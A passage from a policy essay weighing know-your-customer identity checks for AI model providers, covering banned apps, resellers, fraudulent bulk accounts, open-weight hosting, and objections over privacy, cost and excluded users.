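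The check would still affect users the provider had already banned. The woman who told Semafor that she could replace her OpenAI account with a phone number costing less than a dollar would find this much harder if she also had to show a passport. Other users might leave rather than link their legal name to erotic conversations. The app could therefore lose many users even though the provider had found nothing wrong with most of them.

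To reach the app's owner, a provider would have to make the app register as a customer before users could connect their keys. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries might allow this for some apps. But an app that sends requests directly from users' browsers could skip registration, and the provider would have to recognise the app's traffic before it could enforce the requirement.

#### A customer of an overseas reseller

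An authorised reseller could easily pass the provider's checks because it is a real business with real owners. The provider would learn nothing about the reseller's customers unless it required the reseller to check them. The Commerce Department's proposed rule included this requirement for cloud services, and a provider could add it to its contracts. The threat of losing access to all of the provider's models might persuade a legitimate reseller to comply.

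Unauthorised resellers are harder to reach, but they depend on opening accounts in bulk, and identity checks make that more expensive. Anthropic linked almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba over about six weeks in 2026. If each account had needed a different person's ID and a live selfie, the resellers would have had to find that many people. Some people would sell their identity, and at an invented price of $20 each, the resellers would have paid about $500,000, or less than two cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges.

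A large laboratory could afford the higher price, but a small banned deployer buying from a reseller might not want to pay it. The check also wouldn't help once a verified owner had sold the account. The provider would have to notice that an account verified in Ohio was now sending requests day and night from a server in another country. Banks do this kind of ongoing monitoring, but one-off identity checks don't include it.

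#### A firm running open weights on rented machines

The fourth customer is a firm that has downloaded an open-weight model and has no account with the model's developer, so only the cloud company can check the firm. The cloud company probably already knows the firm's name and payment details. A KYC rule might also require the names of the firm's owners, but unless it required information about the application too, the firm could pass the check and run the same harmful chatbot as before.

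The records would become useful if someone complained about the chatbot. The host could close the account, recognise the owners if they returned, and identify them to the police if a crime had taken place. A firm that operated openly would have less to fear from this than one using a false name, which could respond by moving to a bulletproof host or buying its own machines, since a small model needs only modest hardware.

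### Objections and replies

When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents said that skilled hackers would avoid identity verification. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices would be more effective against abuse than know-your-customer rules. The department had already proposed exempting providers with strong programmes for deterring abuse.

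The cases of banned applications partly support the critics. PIRG found the faults in FoloToy's bear by talking to it, and checking the founder's identity would not have revealed them. But a provider that detects abuse can't make a ban last if the customer returns under another name. Identity checks are therefore useful mainly as a supplement to monitoring and testing.

Know-your-customer rules threaten privacy. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule, including its effects on people who want to keep their personal and business information private. A breach could expose passports and facial data, which are harder to replace than a password. SC Media reports that Anthropic's users had already criticised Persona, an identity-verification company, over how long it keeps data.

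Egan and Heim argued that a cloud company could apply their scheme with little more than billing records. That is convincing for large training runs, but less so for model access, where a provider also holds the customer's conversations. Connecting a legal identity to those conversations creates a record that criminals or governments might want. A provider can reduce this danger by having an outside company check the customer's identity document and pass on only the result. The provider still needs some lasting way to recognise the person, because if it deleted everything, it couldn't identify a banned customer who returned. The reasonable compromise is to keep that information for banned customers and delete it sooner for everyone else.

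Customer checks would be most expensive relative to spending for small developers. The Commerce Department estimated that checking one new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. That cost is trivial for a customer spending $50,000 a month, but it would probably exceed the provider's profit on a student who spends $5. A provider might pass on the cost or stop serving such customers. Automated checks should be cheaper, though staff would still have to handle difficult cases.

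Some honest people would fail an identity check. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries but not all, and it refuses scans, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. A refugee or a developer waiting for a new passport could be locked out. The Commerce Department's proposal partly addresses this by letting providers verify customers without documents and requiring a plan for legitimate customers who fail. A deployer could use, for example, a video call, a long payment history or confirmation from an employer or university.

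Checking only riskier customers greatly reduces both the cost of checks and the number of honest people shut out. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives a million new developer accounts a year, a check costs $39, and 1% of honest developers can't produce an accepted ID. Checking everyone would cost $39 million and shut out about 10,000 honest people. Checking only the riskiest 2% would cost $780,000 and shut out about 200.

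Egan and Heim also suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for the largest users of computing power. A model provider would need different triggers for thorough checks. It could ask every deployer for a short description of its product, and reserve identity and ownership checks for products aimed at children, services that resell access, products with very large audiences, and accounts that resemble one it has banned. A dishonest deployer might give a false description or spread its traffic over several accounts, much as some bank customers split their deposits. The provider would catch some of these deployers by comparing their descriptions with their system prompts.

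Respondents warned the Commerce Department that if American cloud companies had to check their customers, they would lose business to foreign companies that didn't. Egan and Heim shared this concern, and feared that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to countries with weaker rules. Banking addresses this problem through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Governments have not created an equivalent for AI.

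Such a body would have no influence over a model that someone has already downloaded. If KYC drove a harmful application to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, the harm per use (the factor *r* in the displacement formula) could increase. Honest customers would leave too, and a universal check would affect far more honest customers than banned ones. This is another reason to check only the riskier uses, where a provider gains most from knowing its customer. Some of the deployers who left would still face checks that don't depend on the model. For example, a toymaker could switch to an open-weight model to avoid an identity check, but it would still need Amazon to approve its brand before selling the toy there.
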